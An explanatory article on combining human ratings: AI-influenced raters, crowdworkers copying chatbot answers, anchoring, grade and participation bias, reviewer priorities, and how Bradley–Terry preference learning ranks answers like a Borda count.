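The chatbot was wrong on one question per participant, and participants answered 72 of these 192 cases correctly (37.5%). To reach 71% overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the others. If these two rates held for every question of each kind, then as more participants were added, a majority vote would approach the correct answer on the 75% of questions where the chatbot was right and the wrong answer on the rest, so it would only match the chatbot's accuracy.

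In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers had more time and better tools. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after seeing an AI answer. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had AI-written suggestions on what to look up. The AI answers were again right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

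These experiments used GPT models from 2023. Newer models would get more of the questions right, but people would still need an independent way to recognise the remaining errors. In the first experiment, people who read arguments for both options before talking to the chatbot were more accurate when it was wrong. This result was exploratory, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

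An organiser can also collect the human raters' answers before showing them the AI's. The aggregator can then count the AI as one more evaluator. If the raters see the AI's answer first, each of their answers already partly includes it.

### Seeing other people's ratings

A rating site that displays the average so far creates the same kind of dependence between people. Suppose each rater forms an independent opinion, looks at the current average, and reports the midpoint of the two. The first rater's opinion then affects every later report. After 100 ratings, it has a weight of 11% in the average instead of 1%. If someone plants a 10 as the first rating of a product that deserves a 6, the final average is about 0.45 points too high, compared with 0.04 if ratings are hidden until the end.

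Suppose 100 people rate something on a site, and each sees the average of the earlier ratings and moves halfway toward it. If everyone is honest and unbiased, the average still converges to the truth, but more slowly. The 100 ratings are worth about 42 independent ones. They also look more precise than they are, because moving halfway to the average roughly halves their spread. A margin of error calculated from that spread is about three times too narrow. The site can prevent this without reweighting by hiding the average from each person until they have rated.

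### Raters who ask a chatbot

Stopping raters from consulting the same AI model at home is harder. Published estimates of how often online workers do this range from 0% to 35%, and most rely on workers' own reports or on unreliable detection software. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) instead observed it directly by matching workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The histories came from 408 people who worked on the research platform Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly.

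Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of all submissions. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years. 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

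How often crowdworkers use AI depends heavily on the task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written ones. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill it in. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), where people assessed posts about well-being, screening flagged 38% of those who started because they had selected and copied text from the task. They may have copied it to paste into a chatbot, but the copying doesn't prove they did.

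Suppose that a share s of ratings are copied from one AI model that overrates an item by 1 point, and that the other raters are unbiased. The average is then too high by s points, which is 0.01 when s is 1% and 0.35 when s is 35%. Copying also reduces the effective number of votes. If all ratings have equally variable errors and only the copied ones are correlated, the average correlation between two raters is s². However many raters it has, the panel is then equivalent to at most 1/s² independent votes, which is 10,000 when s is 1% and about 8 when s is 35%.

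Workers who copy a model's answers may well be more accurate individually, but their majority vote can be less accurate because they share the same errors. If thirteen workers all copy a model that is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right 80% of the time, whereas the majority of thirteen independent workers who are each right 70% of the time would be right 94% of the time. Inferring reliability from agreement would make the result worse, since it overrates workers who copy.

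Removing the few heavy users of AI is more promising. Without the top 5% of workers, the rate of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data would fall from 1.0% to 0.4%. Researchers rarely identify these workers at present, and approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings or fixed choices, which Prolific's detection software doesn't check.

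### Ratings that depend on the rater's own grade

Students tend to rate a course more highly if they got a good grade in it. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh et al., 2020) cites research finding that instructors can often double their odds of high ratings by awarding As instead of Bs or Cs. Conference authors likewise give better marks to reviews that praise their papers. A course with generous grading therefore gets a higher average rating than an equally good one with strict grading, however many students respond.

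Wang and colleagues add one piece of outside information to the usual model of quality, bias and noise. The university knows the grades, and they assume that a student with a higher grade never has a lower bias than a student with a lower grade, in any course. They don't assume how large the biases are. Their method chooses a quality for each course and a bias for each student to minimise

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of bias²

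subject to that ordering. If λ is zero, the method attributes as much as it can to bias. As λ grows without limit, the estimated biases shrink to zero and the result is the plain average.

Knowing only the order of the students' biases is enough to separate bias from quality. Suppose there is no noise and the biases form a continuous range, with the B students in the lower part and the A students in the upper part. With many students, the most generous B student in one course and the least generous A student in another have almost the same bias, so any difference between their ratings must be a difference in quality.

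Wang and colleagues proved that without noise, the method with λ = 0 converges to the courses' true relative qualities as the number of students per course grows. The proof assumes normally distributed biases and certain patterns of grades, such as every grade making up at least a fixed share of every course. The plain average does not converge under these conditions. Without bias, the plain average is the right choice, and a procedure that picks λ from the data converges in both cases. No such proof exists for ratings that contain both bias and noise, as nearly all real ratings do.

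The result depends on the assumed shape of the biases. Suppose that two courses both deserve a 3, but every A student rates 1 point too high and every B student 1 point too low. The first course gives As to 90% of its students and the second to 10%, so their averages are 3.8 and 2.2. The two groups' biases differ by 2 points, so any difference in quality of up to 2 points fits the assumed ordering of biases. With λ = 0, Wang and colleagues' tie-breaking rule selects the smallest biases, which returns the misleading averages of 3.8 and 2.2. Comparing only students with the same grade would work here, because A students give both courses a 4, but it requires the stronger assumption that students with the same grade are equally biased in every course.

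In simulations based on real grades from ten sessions of a statistics course, the method did better than the mean and median when bias was large. However, the ratings were artificial and generated to obey the ordering. Like other shared biases, a bias that is the same for all students cannot be detected from the ratings alone.

### Ratings that never arrive

Someone who had a terrible night in a hotel is more likely to post a review than someone whose stay was just fine, so the people who respond are not the fair sample that averages usually depend on. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) examines what happens when the chance of responding depends on the rating itself.

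In their example, half of the raters would give a 1 and half a 2, so the true average is 1.5. Everyone who would give a 1 does so, but those who would give a 2 respond only with probability q. As the number of raters grows, the observed average approaches

(1 + 2q) / (1 + q)

For q = 0.2, this is 1.17. Collecting 100,000 ratings instead of 100 only brings the average closer to 1.17. The median, a trimmed mean and any weighting by agreement would also fail, because the ratings that could correct the result are missing.

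If someone knows the lowest probability with which any group responds, they can use the ratings to calculate a range for the true average. Suppose that 80% of a hotel's many ratings are 5 stars and 20% are 1 star, and that every kind of guest responds with a probability of at least 0.2. The observed average is 4.2. If all the satisfied guests responded but only a fifth of the dissatisfied ones did, there were five dissatisfied guests for every 1-star rating, and the true average is 2.8. In the opposite case, it is 4.8. Guo and colleagues' method for an unknown number of guests reports the midpoint, 3.8, which could be a full point too high or too low. They proved that this approach has the smallest worst-case error as the number of guests grows.

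When the aggregator knows how many people could have rated, as in a university class, it can work out how many ratings are missing. Guo and colleagues then fill in the missing ratings with a value between the lowest and highest possible scores, chosen according to how many people gave each of those two scores. In their calculations, this was much better than the plain average when response rates could be very low, but not when nearly everyone responded.

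Both methods assume that raters are honest and that everyone with the same opinion is equally likely to respond. They also need a believable lower limit on the response rate, which can't be worked out from the ratings. Following up with a random sample of people who didn't respond would provide that limit and could make the correction unnecessary.

### Error and legitimate difference

Raters who disagree about whether advice should be blunt or gentle may want different things, whereas a disagreement about whether a summary contains a false statement means that some raters are wrong. An aggregator that treats differences in preference as noise will still converge, but the value it converges to will not be a true one.

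One way to separate factual disagreements from differences in priorities is to ask raters to score individual criteria as well as the whole. Reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving an overall rating. Reviewers who disagree about soundness may be able to settle it by checking a proof, but if they agree on all three criteria and still give different overall ratings, they probably weigh the criteria differently.

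Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated how ICLR's 2026 reviewers, as a group, turned these criteria into overall ratings. They assumed only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. They compared each reviewer's rating with the one the group's pattern implied. In a simplified model of the conference, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had followed that pattern. This figure probably includes some noise, and some reviewers may have had good reasons for departing from the pattern that the three criteria didn't cover. Even so, a sizeable share of decisions seems to depend on the priorities of the particular reviewers a paper is assigned.

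Some differences related to groups or values are biases, and a majority vote can amplify them. Suppose that raters call equally borderline comments toxic 50% of the time when one group wrote them and 60% of the time when another group did. With 25 independent raters, the majority calls the first group's comments toxic 50% of the time and the second group's 85%. Singer and colleagues proved a general limit on this effect and described majority voting in small crowds as a "bias accumulator". Their remedy adjusts the thresholds for the two groups until the rates of positive labels differ by no more than a chosen amount. The adjusted rates are accurate only if the two groups' comments are toxic about equally often.

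### Preference learning counts votes like a Borda election

Developers who train AI systems on people's choices between answers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score u and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers a to b = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

The model treats disagreement as noise around scores that everyone shares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters want different things, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

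This follows from the fitting equations. At the best fit, an answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins (apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite). An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. The fit depends only on these totals, not on which answer beat which.

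Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, and forty prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A is the first choice of 60% of the raters and beats every other answer 60 to 40. Yet B has the highest total, so preference learning gives B the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A system trained to maximise the score would produce B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours.

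The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If people compared only A and B, A would win. This gives A's sixty supporters a reason to lie. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last, so B isn't obviously the wrong choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this tendency to favour consensus as a known property of the Borda count. Someone who thinks the majority should decide can instead use Nash learning, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes. It treats the choice of an answer as a game between two players and looks for a strategy that no other answer beats on average. In the example, it chooses A.

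Neither method reliably picks the answer that does the most good overall, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on college admissions. Suppose that information about grants for low-income students annoys 80 students, a loss of 1 point each, and helps the other 20 by 10 points each. Including it has a net benefit of 120 points but loses the comparison by 80 to 20. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three options in which the one with the highest total benefit isn't the best for any individual question, and so loses the Borda count.

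Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, so the ranking is not identifiable. They also proved that, under mild conditions, preference learning does rank answers by their average value if each answer's value varies around its average in the same way and independently of the other answers. The normal practice is therefore sound when disagreement between raters is random error of this kind.

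An aggregator can at least detect when this is doubtful. Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with no labels to show which was which. The answers explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the two parts. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. A version of the new method that ranked answers by the low end of their ranges did so on 13%, though it was two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at predicting which answer people found more helpful. Using the low end is a value judgement too, because it lets whichever group likes an answer least block it.

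### When crowds match experts

Despite these problems, the pooled judgements of non-experts can match expert quality. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues that found this on a range of language tasks. The finding helped make crowdsourcing a standard way to build datasets.

Crowds are well suited to labelling everyday language. Most adults can read a short text and say what it means, so the typical rater is better than chance on most items. The text contains the evidence, and people who work separately make different mistakes. A fixed set of clearly defined labels also makes raters less likely to interpret the question differently. When these conditions hold, the classical theorems apply fairly well, and a simple majority vote is often enough.

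The law and medicine questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiments were much less suitable for majority voting. If each person had been right 55% of the time on every question, independently of the others, a majority vote among about 45 people would have matched the chatbot's 75% accuracy. But adding people helps much less if most people are wrong on many of the questions.

People can also improve on an AI system's answers if they have knowledge that it lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They concluded that people had probably contributed by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were more accurate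 to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. As AI systems improve, there will be fewer tasks on which people are more accurate.

A majority vote of independent raters can still reach the right answer when many of them are worse than chance. By Singer and colleagues' condition, if the good raters are right at least 80% of the time and the rest are always wrong, the good ones must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. But they must be that accurate on every kind of item, including those where flattery, a displayed answer or their own grade would sway them.
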